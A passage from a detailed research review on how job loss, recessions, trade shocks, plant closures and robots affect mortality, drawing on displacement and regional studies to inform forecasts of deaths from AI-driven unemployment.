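| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
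| Denmark, Browning and Heinesen | Men 20–60 | 1–4 | 36% | 36 |
| | | 1–20 | 10% | 111 |
| Sweden, Eliason and Storrie | Men 25–64 | 1–4 | 44% | – |
| | Women | 1–4 | None found | – |
| Netherlands, Bloemen and colleagues | Men 45–59 | 1–5 | 34% | 60 |
| Finland, Gathmann and colleagues | Men 20–49 | 1–5 | 20% | 14 |
| | | 1–20 | 12% | 69 |
| | Women 20–49 | 1–5 | −13% (not significant) | −4 |
| | | 1–20 | 1% (not significant) | 5 |
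| Finland, Zellers and colleagues | Both sexes, 25–55 | Up to 30 | 9% | About 130 |
| China, Song and Lim | State-enterprise workers | Up to about 20 | 50% | – |

The figure of 130 is a rough conversion that starts from the 16% of all people in the Zellers study who had died by 2020 and raises the death rate by 9%.

The relative increases in mortality are much more alike across these studies than the numbers of extra deaths. Over 20 years, displaced men in Denmark and Finland had increases in mortality of 10% and 12%, but the Danish men had 60% more extra deaths because their sample included men up to age 60 and so had a higher baseline death rate. The Dutch five-year total of extra deaths is four times the Finnish one, also mostly because of the baseline. Dutch men in their late forties and fifties had a baseline five-year risk of dying of about 1.8%, compared with 0.7% for the younger Finns.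 A forecaster can therefore borrow a relative increase from these studies more reliably than a number of deaths.

### Women and partners

Gathmann and colleagues found that the partners of displaced men were 0.10 percentage points more likely to die within five years (an increase of 28%) and 0.41 points more likely within 20 years (14%). Adding the men's own deaths gives 110 extra deaths for every 10,000 displaced men. The journal version, *In Sickness and in Health* (2025), reports the same total and attributes 40% of it to partners. After a woman lost her job, neither she nor her partner had a higher risk of dying.

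Lower pay doesn't obviously explain the difference between the sexes. At its largest, the gap in annual earnings between displaced workers and those who kept their jobs was about 33% for men and 31% for women. The men did lose more in euros, and the fall in family income accounts for about a quarter of their extra deaths. Partners barely changed how much they worked, and Gathmann and colleagues found little sign that widowhood explained the partners' deaths. Losing the role of breadwinner doesn't seem to explain the difference between the sexes either, since men who had been the main earner in a traditional couple had a smaller increase in mortality than other displaced men.

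The partner result could reflect selection, because couples share habits, neighborhoods and often health problems. If displaced men were already slightly unhealthier, their partners probably were too, and both would have died at somewhat higher rates even without a closure. The results for displaced women count against this, because the same kind of selection should have appeared among them and their partners. So does the comparison with couples in which the man lost his job later, whose death rates had been similar beforehand. Still, this is one study of one recession, and nobody has repeated it elsewhere.

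Every man in the sample had a partner, so applying the 1,100 figure to all displaced men would include partner deaths even for single men. The sample also provides no evidence on how single men fare.

The absence of an effect among women is better supported, since neither the Swedish nor the Finnish researchers found one. Women's lower death rates make any effect harder to detect, but Gathmann and colleagues detected a 14% increase among the female partners of displaced men, so they would probably have noticed a similar increase among displaced women. The pooled Finnish result is also consistent with this pattern. If mortality rises by 12% among men and 1% among women, and about two-thirds of the deaths are men's, the increase for both sexes together would be roughly 8 or 9%, close to the 9% that Zellers and colleagues found.

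However, the Norwegian women in Black and colleagues' study suffered lasting damage to their cardiovascular health, and in the American survey that Yu and colleagues analyzed, the association between layoffs and death did not differ significantly by sex. Assuming a smaller effect on women is therefore safer than assuming none.

### Which deaths increase

Most of the extra deaths in Denmark were from heart disease, stroke and other diseases of the circulatory system. Displaced men died of these at 2.4 times the usual rate in the year of the closure. Circulatory disease was involved in about 21 of the 36 extra deaths per 10,000 men in the first four years, and about 70 of the 111 over 20 years. Similarly, displaced men in Finland were 44% more likely to die of heart disease within five years, which accounts for more than half of their extra deaths.

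In Denmark, suicide increased more in relative terms but caused far fewer deaths. The suicide rate among displaced men was more than four times as high in the first year, but that was 15 suicides among 33,070 men. Over four years, the increase added about 5 deaths per 10,000, and after ten years the difference was no longer significant. In Finland, suicides among displaced men were 30% higher over 20 years, and in Sweden suicide and alcohol were the only causes of death that clearly increased. The Dutch study found no measurable rise in suicide.

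Deaths from alcohol-related disease rose early among displaced workers in Denmark, but the rise had almost disappeared by year 10. This suggests that closures hastened deaths among men who already drank heavily. The death rate rose again in years 11 to 15, to 60% above the comparison group's. Browning and Heinesen suggest that some of these later deaths may be among men who began drinking heavily after they lost their jobs. Zellers and colleagues also found more deaths from alcohol, suicide, accidents and violence among displaced Finns at every length of follow-up.

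The studies disagree most about cancer deaths. Browning and Heinesen found no significant increase over 20 years. Zellers and colleagues found one only in the later periods, which makes sense if displaced workers smoke more and cancer takes decades to develop. Bloemen and colleagues reported an increase in smoking-related cancers within five years and attributed it to changes in lifestyle, but this is hard to believe because lung cancer rarely kills people so soon after they start smoking. Their category also contains only 36 deaths. Among the 1,424 deaths from cancers of the chest organs in their data, the increase was only 8% and not statistically significant. Chance, or a history of heavier smoking at the firms that closed, seems a more likely explanation. They also found that displaced men were more than twice as likely to die of a stroke. That result is only just significant, but it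 fits the Danish results and the effects of acute stress better than the cancer finding does.

In Denmark, more displaced men died of heart attacks and strokes, but hospitals did not admit more of them for these conditions. Browning and Heinesen point out that many people die before they reach a hospital. They also suggest that stress makes an attack more severe in men who would have had one anyway, which would raise deaths without raising admissions.

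### Why the estimates differ

How a job ended seems to matter less than one might expect. In the Netherlands, the estimated effect on five-year mortality was 0.60 percentage points for workers at firms that closed, and 0.39 when the sample included everyone who left a firm that had lost at least 40% of its staff. If managers had been dismissing the sick, the second estimate should have been higher, but the broader group also includes men who quit for better jobs, which would lower it. In Finland, Gathmann and colleagues found higher mortality among displaced men after both mass layoffs and closures, with a weaker effect on partners. The Dutch estimate for bankruptcies alone was close to zero, even though bankrupt firms rarely gave severance pay. But only 1,552 workers lost jobs that way, so the estimate is too imprecise to show that bankruptcies are harmless.

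Tenure makes a large difference in the Dutch data. When Bloemen and colleagues included men who had been at their firms for one to five years, the estimated increase in mortality fell from 0.60 points to 0.15, which was not statistically significant. When they kept only men with at least ten years, it rose to 0.75. They suggest that men with short tenure adapt more easily. But the Danish study still found a 36% increase over four years, even though 43% of its displaced men had been at their firm for less than five years. In Pennsylvania, lowering the minimum tenure from six years to three changed the estimate little. These studies don't establish how much displacement harms people who change jobs often, and they barely cover people who were in and out of work beforehand.

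Age affects the relative increase in mortality, but not consistently. In China and Pennsylvania, the increase was larger for people who lost their jobs young. Dutch men under 52 had almost the same increase in percentage points as older men, which implies a larger relative increase for the younger men, since fewer of them would have died anyway. But the Finnish men, the youngest group in the table, had the smallest relative increase in the first five years. Finland's health care covers everyone regardless of employment, but that can't fully explain the result, because Denmark's does too.

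Researchers and journals may also have left null results unpublished. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so if only significant results are published, small studies will tend to show big effects. The Chinese study of 3,494 workers and the study of 590,823 by Zellers and colleagues fit this pattern, with hazard ratios of 1.50 and 1.09, though they also differ in country, period and method. Some null results were published, including the one by Martikainen and colleagues and an earlier Danish paper by Browning, Danø and Heinesen (2006), which found no increase in hospital stays for stress-related disease. Nobody knows how many others were not. The large register studies are less exposed to this problem because they can measure a small effect fairly precisely, and for men they find a long-run increase in mortality of about 10%.

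## Why can death rates fall in a recession if job loss raises the risk of dying?

People who lose their jobs are a small part of the population, and a recession also changes things that affect everybody, such as air pollution and traffic. In the United States, most of the deaths that a recession prevents are among people over 65, few of whom had jobs. So mortality can rise a lot among workers who lose their jobs and still fall slightly across the whole population.

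### Death rates when unemployment rises

The economist Christopher Ruhm started the modern debate with a 2000 study of US states from 1972 to 1991. Harvey Brenner had claimed in the 1970s that unemployment raises death rates, using figures for one place over time, which cannot separate unemployment from everything else that changed over the same years. Ruhm compared states with each other instead:

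ln(M) = state effect + year effect + γU + controls

M is a state's death rate in a given year and U is its unemployment rate. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as those between Nevada and Utah. The year effect removes changes that affect every state at once, such as a new heart drug. γ then measures how a state's death rate changes relative to other states' when its unemployment rises relative to theirs. Ruhm estimated that one extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the death rate by about 0.5%. *Deaths Rise in Good Economic Times* (Gerdtham and Ruhm, 2006) found a 0.4% drop across 23 OECD countries between 1960 and 1997.

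*Recessions, Healthy No More?* (Ruhm, 2013) extended the American data to 2009 and found a weaker pattern. Ruhm let the effect change linearly over time, and the estimate for one extra point of unemployment went from −0.54% in 1976 to +0.08% in 2009, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates also depended heavily on the years included. With five-year windows, they went from +0.55% for 1995–99 to −1.16% for 1999–2003, so a study of only a few years can find an effect in either direction. In Spain, however, *Business cycle and mortality in Spain* found that from 1999 to 2016 death rates still fell when local unemployment rose.

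American estimates weakened partly because some states aged much faster than others. Between 1978 and 2006, the share of people over 65 rose by 3 percentage points in Michigan and by less than 1 point in California. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (Stevens, Miller and colleagues, 2011) reproduced Ruhm's original result. Adding data up to 2006 cut the estimate to about 0.2%, and adjusting for age raised it to 0.33%.

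*Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a single shock, the Great Recession of 2007–09, by comparing 741 local labor markets that it affected to different degrees. The unemployment rate rose by 6.7 percentage points in the hardest-hit quarter of these areas and by 2.9 in the least affected quarter. For each year from 2003 to 2016, the model estimates how much an area's death rate differed from its 2006 level for each percentage point that its unemployment rate rose between 2007 and 2009. The yearly estimates show whether death rates were already diverging before the recession and how long the effect lasted.

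Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the age-adjusted death rate by 0.50% in 2007–09 (standard error 0.15) and by 0.58% in 2010–16, though the later estimate is much less certain (standard error 0.34). Unemployment rose by 4.6 points in the average area, which implies a 2.3% lower death rate. When Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed more than 300 experts in 2023, half predicted that the recession had raised mortality and only 27% predicted a fall.

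| Study | Places and years | Change in death rate per extra point of unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruhm's 2000 study | US states, 1972–91 | −0.5% |
| Gerdtham and Ruhm | 23 OECD countries, 1960–97 | −0.4% |
| Stevens and colleagues | US states, 1978–2006 | −0.33% |
| Ruhm, extended data | US states, 1976–2009 | −0.30% on average, near zero by 2009 |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | 741 US areas, 2007–09 | −0.50% |

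The last two rows partly conflict. However, Ruhm's estimates for recent years are imprecise and turned somewhat more negative again in samples that start after 1997, so they don't rule out a real fall in mortality during the Great Recession.

Migration may have distorted the 0.50% estimate. Fewer working-age people moved to hard-hit areas, and if the population figures missed some of that change, the death rates would be wrong. To check, Finkelstein and colleagues followed 6.6 million Medicare enrollees and assigned each to the area where they lived in 2003. The estimate for 2007–09 fell from 0.51% to 0.37%, which is still distinguishable from zero.

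A more basic limitation of every study in the table is that comparing places can't detect effects that a recession has on the whole country equally, such as a stock-market crash that frightens retirees everywhere. Economists call this the missing intercept. Ruhm (2015), in *Health Effects of Economic Crises*, estimated that severe national recessions in the US lowered mortality about twice as much as the rise in unemployment alone would predict, which suggests that the missing effect is not a large increase in deaths. But Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years in which mortality fell in small recessions and rose in large ones. They found no such reversal in their own data as the shock grew.

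Their ten-year follow-up may also be too short. They cite Schwandt and von Wachter, who found that Americans who entered the labor market during a recession had higher mortality decades later.

### Whose deaths, and from what

Heart disease accounts for the largest share of the deaths avoided. It made up nearly half of the total reduction in the Great Recession, when each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered cardiovascular mortality by 0.65%. Deaths in car crashes fell by a larger percentage, as they do in almost all of these studies (3% per point in Ruhm's 2000 study), but they are rare enough to account for only 7% of the total reduction. Finkelstein and colleagues found no change in cancer deaths, which they consider reassuring because an undercount of the population would have distorted cancer death rates too.

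Suicide follows unemployment less consistently. Ruhm's 2000 study found that suicides rose 1.3% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, and they also rose with unemployment in the Spanish data. But in the areas that the Great Recession hit harder, suicide rates fell, by 1.7% per point in 2010–16. In Ruhm's extended data, deaths from cancer and from accidental poisoning, which includes many drug overdoses, had begun to rise with unemployment, contrary to the general pattern.

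About three-quarters of the deaths avoided in the Great Recession were among people aged 65 and over. Stevens and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier decades, when a one-point drop in unemployment meant about 6,700 more deaths a year. Fewer than 10% of those deaths were among people aged 25 to 64, and 70% were among people over 70. For most five-year age groups between 25 and 59, they found little relationship between unemployment and the death rate.

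Among adults with a high school diploma or less, mortality fell by 0.80% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment in 2007–09, but it did not fall among adults with more schooling. Less educated workers also lose more income in recessions, so mortality fell in the group that, as a whole, lost more income.

### What saves lives in a slump

Ruhm's original explanation was that people with less work have more time to exercise and look after themselves, and less money for cigarettes and alcohol. If that were the main cause, a group's death rate should follow the group's own employment. Stevens and colleagues tested this by sex and age and found that it mostly didn't. Deaths among people over 62 followed the employment of younger people instead. The explanation also doesn't fit the timing in the Great Recession, when death rates dropped at once, because the benefits of quitting smoking build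 up over 10 to 15 years.

Stevens and colleagues proposed that death rates fall in recessions because nursing homes are better staffed. Nursing aides earn little, and in a boom many of them can find better jobs, which leaves nursing homes short of staff. Between 1983 and 2002, deaths in nursing homes fell by more than 5% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, while deaths elsewhere hardly changed. Among women, the link between unemployment and mortality was also stronger in states where more elderly women lived in nursing homes. The journal version, by Stevens, Miller and colleagues (2015), reaches the same conclusion. But the nursing-home estimate was smaller and no longer significant when they included data up to 2006, and they found no significant relationship for 1989–2002.

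Finkelstein and colleagues found no support for this mechanism in the Great Recession. For each percentage point rise in unemployment, death rates fell by the same 0.5% among older people who had recently been in a nursing home and those who had not. Nursing staff hours did not rise in harder-hit areas. The mechanism may have mattered in the tight labor market of the late 1990s but not later, or place of death may have been too crude a measure to establish it.

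The best-supported mechanism for the Great Recession is cleaner air. When factories, power plants and trucks run less, they emit fewer fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood and damage the heart. Each percentage-point rise in an area's unemployment rate lowered its PM2.5 by about 0.18 micrograms per cubic meter over 2007–16, or 1.7% of the average level. Cleaner air fits the immediate drop in mortality, the prominence of heart disease in that drop, and the larger benefit for less educated people, who tend to breathe dirtier air.

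How much of the fall in mortality came from pollution is much less certain. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated it in three ways:

- They multiplied the fall in PM2.5 by a published estimate of how daily pollution affects deaths among the elderly. This explains 17–35% of the reduction, if a year of cleaner air has 365 times the effect of a day.
- They added each county's change in pollution to the regression. The effect of unemployment shrank from 0.50% to 0.39%, so pollution explains about a fifth. Errors in measuring pollution would make this too low.
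- They used only the changes in pollution that came from economic shocks in upwind counties, which reduces the measurement problem. Pollution could then explain the whole reduction.

So the answer is at least a fifth and possibly all of it.

### How both findings can be true

The change in a country's deaths has two parts:

change in total deaths = N × m × r + D × e

In the forecasting formula, N × m × r is the number of extra deaths among displaced workers in one year. D is the number of deaths in the whole population in a normal year, and e is the percentage change in D that comes from cleaner air, emptier roads and anything else that doesn't depend on a person's own job.

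About 2.4 million Americans died in 2006. If one extra point of unemployment lowers the death rate by 0.5%, total deaths fall by 12,000. One point of unemployment is about 1.5 million people. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of them were displaced workers with a baseline death rate of 4 per 1,000, and that displacement doubled that rate, as it roughly did for long-serving Pennsylvania men in the first three years. Job loss would then add 6,000 deaths. For total deaths to fall by 12,000 anyway, the recession's other effects must lower deaths by 18,000, which is 0.75% of the total, so e is −0.75%. With the 36% increase that Browning and Heinesen found over four years in Denmark, job loss adds only about 2,200 deaths, and e is about −0.6%.

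More people lose jobs in a recession than the rise in unemployment suggests, because many find work again quickly. Even if N were three times as large, the Danish increase in mortality risk would add only about 6,500 deaths. A 0.5% fall in deaths among people over 65, who account for nearly three-quarters of all deaths, would by itself prevent about 8,700.

The finding that job loss raises a worker's risk of dying is therefore consistent with the finding that death rates fall in recessions. The calculation also shows that the fall in total deaths is not evidence that job loss is harmless.

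Some studies of individuals contradict the aggregate results. Halliday, in *Are Recessions Bad for Your Health?*, estimated that between 1984 and 1993 a one-point rise in the unemployment rate raised the risk of dying in the next year by 6% for working-age American men, with no such effect on women or the elderly. That increase, 24 deaths per 100,000, is an average over all working-age men, whether or not they lost a job. Applied to the country's roughly 45 million men aged 30 to 60, it implies about 11,000 extra deaths. Halliday calculates 360 by applying it only to the 1.5 million newly unemployed.

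A 6% rise in men's average death rate for each extra point of unemployment is too large for job loss to explain. One extra point puts about 1 man in 100 out of work, so the death rate of those men would have to become seven times as high. No study of displaced workers has found an increase close to that. Rising unemployment may also have harmed men who kept their jobs, or the 6% estimate may be far too high. The near-zero estimates that Stevens and colleagues found for most working-age groups favor the second explanation.

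Findings on illness also conflict. *Health and Health Inequality during the Great Recession* (Wang, Wang and Halliday, 2017) found that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment led to about 8% more reports of poor health, while Finkelstein and colleagues found slightly better self-reported health in harder-hit states.

### Finland, where one study measured both

In *Are some populations resilient to recessions?*, Avendano, Moustgaard and Martikainen (2016) followed 698,484 Finns aged 25 to 65 through the crash of the early 1990s and the recovery, up to 2007. They estimated how death rates varied with each person's change in employment over the previous year and, in the same model, with the unemployment rate in the person's region. The table gives the results as death rate ratios. The first two rows are relative to people who stayed employed, and the third gives the effect of one extra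 percentage point of regional unemployment.

| | Men, 1989–96 | Women, 1989–96 | Men, 1997–2007 | Women, 1997–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost a job | 2.10 | 1.51 | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| Found a job after unemployment | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.89 | 1.34 |
| One more point of regional unemployment | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Men who lost a job had twice the death rate of men who kept one, but regional unemployment made no measurable difference. The model controls for each person's own employment, so the third row estimates how a local slump affects people with the same employment status.

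Avendano and colleagues stress that the doubling is not a causal estimate, because their data don't show why a job ended. The second row suggests considerable selection, since men who had just found work had almost as high a death rate as men who had just lost it. That makes sense if poor health leads to unstable employment. Zellers and colleagues counted only closures and mass layoffs in the same recession and found an increase of 9%.

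Even if job loss doubled a person's risk of dying, the effect would be hard to see in regional figures, because one more job loss per 100 people would raise the regional death rate by only about 1%. If job loss raised the risk by 9%, the regional rate would rise by about 0.1%. The 95% interval for men in the third row runs from −2% to +1% in the recession years.

The Finnish result is also closer to the American one than it looks. The sample stops at 65, so it omits the ages at which most of the American reduction occurred. Unemployment rose by 13 to 17.7 points in every region, so the regions differ little in how hard the recession hit them. When Avendano and colleagues removed each region's long-run trend from its unemployment rate, one extra point lowered men's mortality by 2% in 1989–96. They suggest that stable wages and generous benefits protected Finns from the recession. That might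 explain why death rates didn't rise, but not why they didn't fall.

Among the most educated men, however, mortality rose by 7% for each extra percentage point of regional unemployment during the crash, mainly because of heart disease and suicide. This result disappeared when Avendano and colleagues instead measured the economy by the share of people in work, so it may not be real.

### What this means for an AI forecast

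If a forecaster expects AI to raise unemployment by 10 points and applies the Great Recession estimate of 0.5% fewer deaths per point, the forecast is 5% fewer deaths, or about 120,000 a year at 2006 levels. But that estimate comes from a slump in which people lost work because the economy was producing less. AI could raise unemployment while output and electricity use grow. Air pollution might then stay the same or get worse, which would remove the largest known source of the fall in deaths.

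Other parts of the recession effect might carry over to an AI transition. People without jobs don't commute, so there could be fewer fatal crashes, and nursing homes might find it easier to hire. Nobody has measured these effects separately from a recession, so a forecaster can't subtract the pollution part and keep the rest. It would be just as arbitrary to assume that death rates would rise instead.

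Finkelstein and colleagues also expect that a recession would lower death rates less, or even raise them, if it displaced unusually many long-serving workers. They note that unemployment can rise mainly because firms hire fewer people, in which case few workers experience the kind of job loss that Sullivan and von Wachter studied. If employers respond to AI mostly by leaving posts unfilled, a rise in the unemployment rate would be a poor guide to N.

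A forecaster estimating the change in a country's total deaths therefore has to combine the formula's result with explicit assumptions about how pollution, traffic and care will change.

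## Did trade, plant closures and robots raise death rates in the places they hit?

In the United States, death rates rose more in areas that lost factory work to imports, robots or plant closures than in similar areas that lost less. One recent estimate puts the gap between the areas most and least exposed to Mexican competition at about 2%. A forecaster can't use that estimate as r because it covers all residents, and about half of the extra deaths were among people who were already 65 or older when the trade agreement began.

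### What Case and Deaton argued about work

Much of this research responds to the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who reported that death rates were rising among middle-aged white Americans with little education. They called deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease "deaths of despair". Case and Deaton (2017) traced these deaths to "cumulative disadvantage" among people without a college degree. In their account, each generation of less educated workers started out in worse jobs than the one before, and disadvantages then built up in their marriages, their children's lives and their own health. They called this explanation preliminary.

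In Case and Deaton's account, sudden job loss plays only a small part, and the trigger is the kind of work available to someone at 20 rather than a dismissal at 45. They doubted that people's current incomes could fully explain the deaths, and they expected that even successful policies on jobs and pay would take many years to reduce mortality. Chicago Booth's *Mortality Rates for Poorly Educated US Whites Are Growing* quotes their view that widespread opioid prescribing "added fuel to the flames". Their account gives no estimate of deaths per lost job.

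Studies of local economic shocks test the narrower claim that deaths rise in a place after it loses jobs. Finding such a rise in deaths is consistent with Case and Deaton's longer story but doesn't establish it.

### How researchers compared places

Areas that lose factories differ from other areas in ways that might have raised their death rates anyway. Researchers therefore look for economic shocks whose size in each area depended on something unrelated to health there.

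Pierce and Schott (2018), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, used a change in trade law. In the 1990s Chinese goods already paid low US tariffs, but the president and Congress had to renew them every year. Without renewal, tariffs would have jumped to rates that Congress set in 1930. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent, which made it much safer for firms to move production to China. The gap between the two tariffs measures how much risk the law removed for each industry, and a county's exposure is the average gap across its jobs:

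exposure = sum over industries of (share of the county's 1990 jobs) × (1930 tariff − normal tariff)

Industries that face no tariffs, such as services, have a tariff gap of zero. Differences in 1930 tariff rates account for 79% of the variation in the gap across industries, and those rates can't have been a response to job losses 60 years later. Pierce and Schott tracked death rates in 3,122 counties from 1990 to 2013. Overdose deaths in more exposed counties diverged from those in other counties only after 2000.

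*Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) uses a similar measure for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. The measure gives an industry more weight if its tariff on Mexican goods had been high and Mexico was a strong exporter in it. The data cover 722 local labor markets from 1986 to 2008. The paper compares areas with similar shares of manufacturing jobs, so the differences in exposure come mostly from what the local factories made.

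*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compares 112 counties that were near car assembly plants operating in 1999 and in the top fifth nationally for manufacturing employment. In 29 of them, a plant in the same labor market closed between 2002 and 2009, and in the other 83 the plants stayed open through 2016. Venkataramani and colleagues argue that companies usually announced closures with little warning and that the decisions had little to do with how productive a plant was.

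O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, studied industrial robots between 1993 and 2007, using variation in automation that was meant to be independent of local conditions.

### How much death rates rose

| Study | Deaths counted | Comparison | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pierce and Schott | Drug overdoses, all ages | County at the 75th percentile of exposure vs. the 25th | 2–3 per 100,000 a year |
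| Venkataramani and colleagues | Opioid overdoses, ages 18–65 | Car plant closed vs. stayed open, five years later | 8.6 per 100,000 a year |
| O'Brien and colleagues | All causes, ages 45–54 | One more robot per 1,000 workers | 8 per 100,000 men, 4 per 100,000 women |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | All causes, all ages | Most vs. least exposed quarter of areas, 1994–2008 | 1.9% |

Pierce and Schott's 2–3 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 are an increase of roughly half on the 2000 average of 5, but only about 0.3% of deaths from all causes. The NAFTA estimate is much larger in absolute terms, because 1.9% of a death rate of about 880 per 100,000 is 17 extra deaths. For an area with average exposure, the NAFTA increase was 0.68% (standard error 0.19). If that held nationwide, it would be about 15,000 extra deaths a year in the 1990s, but as with the recession studies, comparing places can't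 show whether it did.

Venkataramani and colleagues put the increase in opioid deaths after car-plant closures at 85%. Their estimate is 8.6 extra deaths per 100,000, which is 72% of the comparison counties' rate of 12 at that point. The 85% implies an expected rate of about 10, probably because the counties that lost plants had lower rates beforehand. With either baseline, the 95% interval of 2.6 to 14.6 extra deaths means the increase could be anything from about a quarter to well over 100%.

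The robot figures come from a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The summary gives the unit as 1,000 factory workers, but the measure counts workers in all industries. It also mistakenly reports a 12% increase in overdose deaths, when 12% is automation's share of the rise in those deaths over the period. About 540 in 100,000 American men aged 45 to 54 died each year around 2000, so 8 more deaths per 100,000 is an increase of about 1.5%.

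### Who died, and of what

The NAFTA study has the fullest breakdown by age and sex. Mortality rose most among men who were 25 to 44 in 1994, whose employment also fell the most. Their mortality rose 8.9% more in the most exposed areas than in the least exposed. But few people die at those ages, so men aged 25 to 64 account for only about a third of the extra deaths. People under 25 account for a little under a tenth, and people aged 65 and over, whose employment NAFTA barely affected, account for about half. Three-quarters of those older people were women, mostly widows.

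Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the widows had depended on money from children or grandchildren who lost their jobs. In a national survey from the same years, widows over 65 received twice as much money from younger relatives as married women did. This fits their explanation, but nobody has linked individual widows' deaths to their children's job losses.

The studies disagree about causes of death. Pierce and Schott found an increase only in overdoses, and only among white people, mostly aged 20 to 54. They found no effect on suicide, alcoholic liver disease or any of 16 broad categories of disease. An earlier draft, Pierce and Schott (2016), reported more suicides and fewer fatal heart attacks in exposed counties. Because the suicide result did not hold between drafts, it is a weak basis for forecasting suicides. O'Brien and colleagues found more overdoses, suicides, homicides and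 deaths from heart disease, in patterns that varied by age and sex. NAFTA raised deaths from almost every major cause.

Statistical power may explain part of the disagreement over disease. Finkelstein and colleagues also estimated that Chinese imports raised mortality from all causes by 1.54% (standard error 0.65), or about 13 deaths per 100,000, for each percentage-point fall in the share of adults with a job. Spread over heart disease, cancer and the other large categories, this would be an increase of 1 or 2% in each, which is hard to detect in county data. Overdoses were rare enough in 2000 that an increase of two deaths per 100,000 was easier to detect.

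### What else was happening in those places

None of these studies can fully rule out the effects of other changes in the same counties at the same time, as Venkataramani and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. The closures they studied took place in only 10 labor markets, so an unrelated change in two or three of them could move the estimate a lot. One possibility is a larger local supply of opioids, which the next section examines. Their results are more credible because overdose deaths followed similar paths before the closures in counties that lost a plant and those that didn't, then rose for five years in the counties that lost one. In less industrial counties near closed plants, the estimated increase was much smaller and not statistically significant.

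Pierce and Schott controlled for the number of opioid laws each state had passed, which made little difference. They also ran a stricter version that controlled for everything that changed statewide in a given year. This made the estimate much less precise, although an increase after 2000 was still visible. In the NAFTA study, the estimates barely changed after adjusting for Chinese imports or for 1990 cancer death rates, which predict where OxyContin's maker first marketed it most heavily. They were also similar within the South alone and somewhat smaller at the county level.

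Another weakness is that Venkataramani and colleagues couldn't get occupations from the death certificates, so they had to treat everyone living near a closed plant as exposed, including people with no connection to it. They note that errors in assigning exposure could make the estimate too small.

Migration could bias the results in either direction. When a displaced worker leaves the county and dies elsewhere, the death is counted in the new county. When healthy young people leave, the death rate among those who remain goes up even if nobody's health has changed. Venkataramani and colleagues found no significant change in migration after closures, and Finkelstein and colleagues found no net loss of population or shift in its age and sex. Neither check would detect healthy people leaving while less healthy people of the same age and sex arrived.

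Car-making is also an unusual industry. The 112 counties were home to 2.7% of Americans aged 18 to 65 and were in regions where the industry had long been important to the economy and local identity. Venkataramani and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other settings.

### Factory jobs and other jobs

The previous section described falling death rates in areas that lost more work in the Great Recession, which seem to contradict the findings in this section. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the kind of job lost explains the difference. Manufacturing accounted for 82% of the jobs that areas lost to NAFTA and 91% of those lost to Chinese imports, but only 15% of those lost in the Great Recession.

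They then split each area's job losses in the Great Recession into manufacturing and everything else. For each percentage point that the employment rate fell, mortality rose by 1.4% if the lost jobs were in manufacturing (standard error 0.4) and fell by 1.1% if they were not (standard error 0.2). Treating the two effects as additive gives:

change in death rate (%) = 1.4 × factory points lost − 1.1 × other points lost

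A one-point loss with the Great Recession's mix of jobs changes mortality by 0.15 × 1.4 − 0.85 × 1.1, a fall of about 0.7%. With the mix of jobs lost to Chinese imports, mortality rises by about 1.2%, reasonably close to the 1.54% measured directly. On these numbers, a local slump raises mortality if more than about 44% of the lost jobs are in factories.

It isn't clear why factory jobs would be special. Finkelstein and colleagues found that losses of factory jobs went with higher mortality whether men aged 25 to 44 or other people had held the jobs, so the large share of working-age men in factories probably isn't the explanation. They suggest that factory workers had more to lose because their jobs paid unusually well and lasted unusually long. That fits the Pennsylvania result, in which mortality rose more among men who lost more pay. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026)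 reports a similar split for illness rather than deaths. Where robots spread, manufacturing workers' health got worse on all three measures. Other workers more often felt that their health had declined, but they had better mental health and scored better on a more objective measure.

The split between factory and other jobs is still less secure than the NAFTA result. The Great Recession regression adjusts only for fixed differences between areas and for national changes from year to year, whereas the NAFTA regression also allows death rates to change differently over time in areas with more manufacturing. Most of the factory effect also came late, at 0.4% per point in 2007–09 and 1.8% in 2010–16. Factory job losses may take years to raise death rates, or something else may have raised them in factory regions after 2010.

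Pierce and Schott suggested that their results might give some indication of AI's effects if it caused job losses that were as sudden and as geographically concentrated. A forecaster who applies a trade estimate to lost office jobs assumes that the sector doesn't matter, but the only direct test so far indicates that it does.

### From places to workers

As a share of an area's deaths, the previous section's two-part formula is:

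place-level increase = s × r + spillover

Here s is the share of the area's deaths that would normally occur among the displaced workers. The spillover is the change in deaths among everyone else, as a share of all deaths in the area.

Finkelstein and colleagues convert their place-level estimate into an effect per displaced worker. They estimate that mortality rises 1.5% for each percentage-point fall in the employment rate, and they use an estimate from other research that 10% of workers must be displaced to cause a fall of that size. Dividing 1.5% by 10% gives a 15% increase in mortality per displaced worker. That is close to the long-run figure in Sullivan and von Wachter's Pennsylvania study, so it looks like strong support for their finding.

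The 1.5% is a share of all deaths, but the 10% is a share of workers. Suppose an area has 100,000 residents, 880 deaths a year and 40,000 workers, of whom 4,000 lose their jobs. At a baseline rate of 4 per 1,000, about 16 of them would die each year anyway. That is about 1.8% of the area's deaths, so s is about 1.8%, not 10%. A 1.5% rise in the area's deaths is about 13 people. If all 13 were displaced workers, r would be about 80%. If only those aged 25 to 64 were, roughly four in ten of the extra deaths, r would be about a third. Doubling the number of displaced workers would halve both figures. The place-level data therefore fit a wide range of values for r, and the match at 15% is much weaker evidence than it seems.

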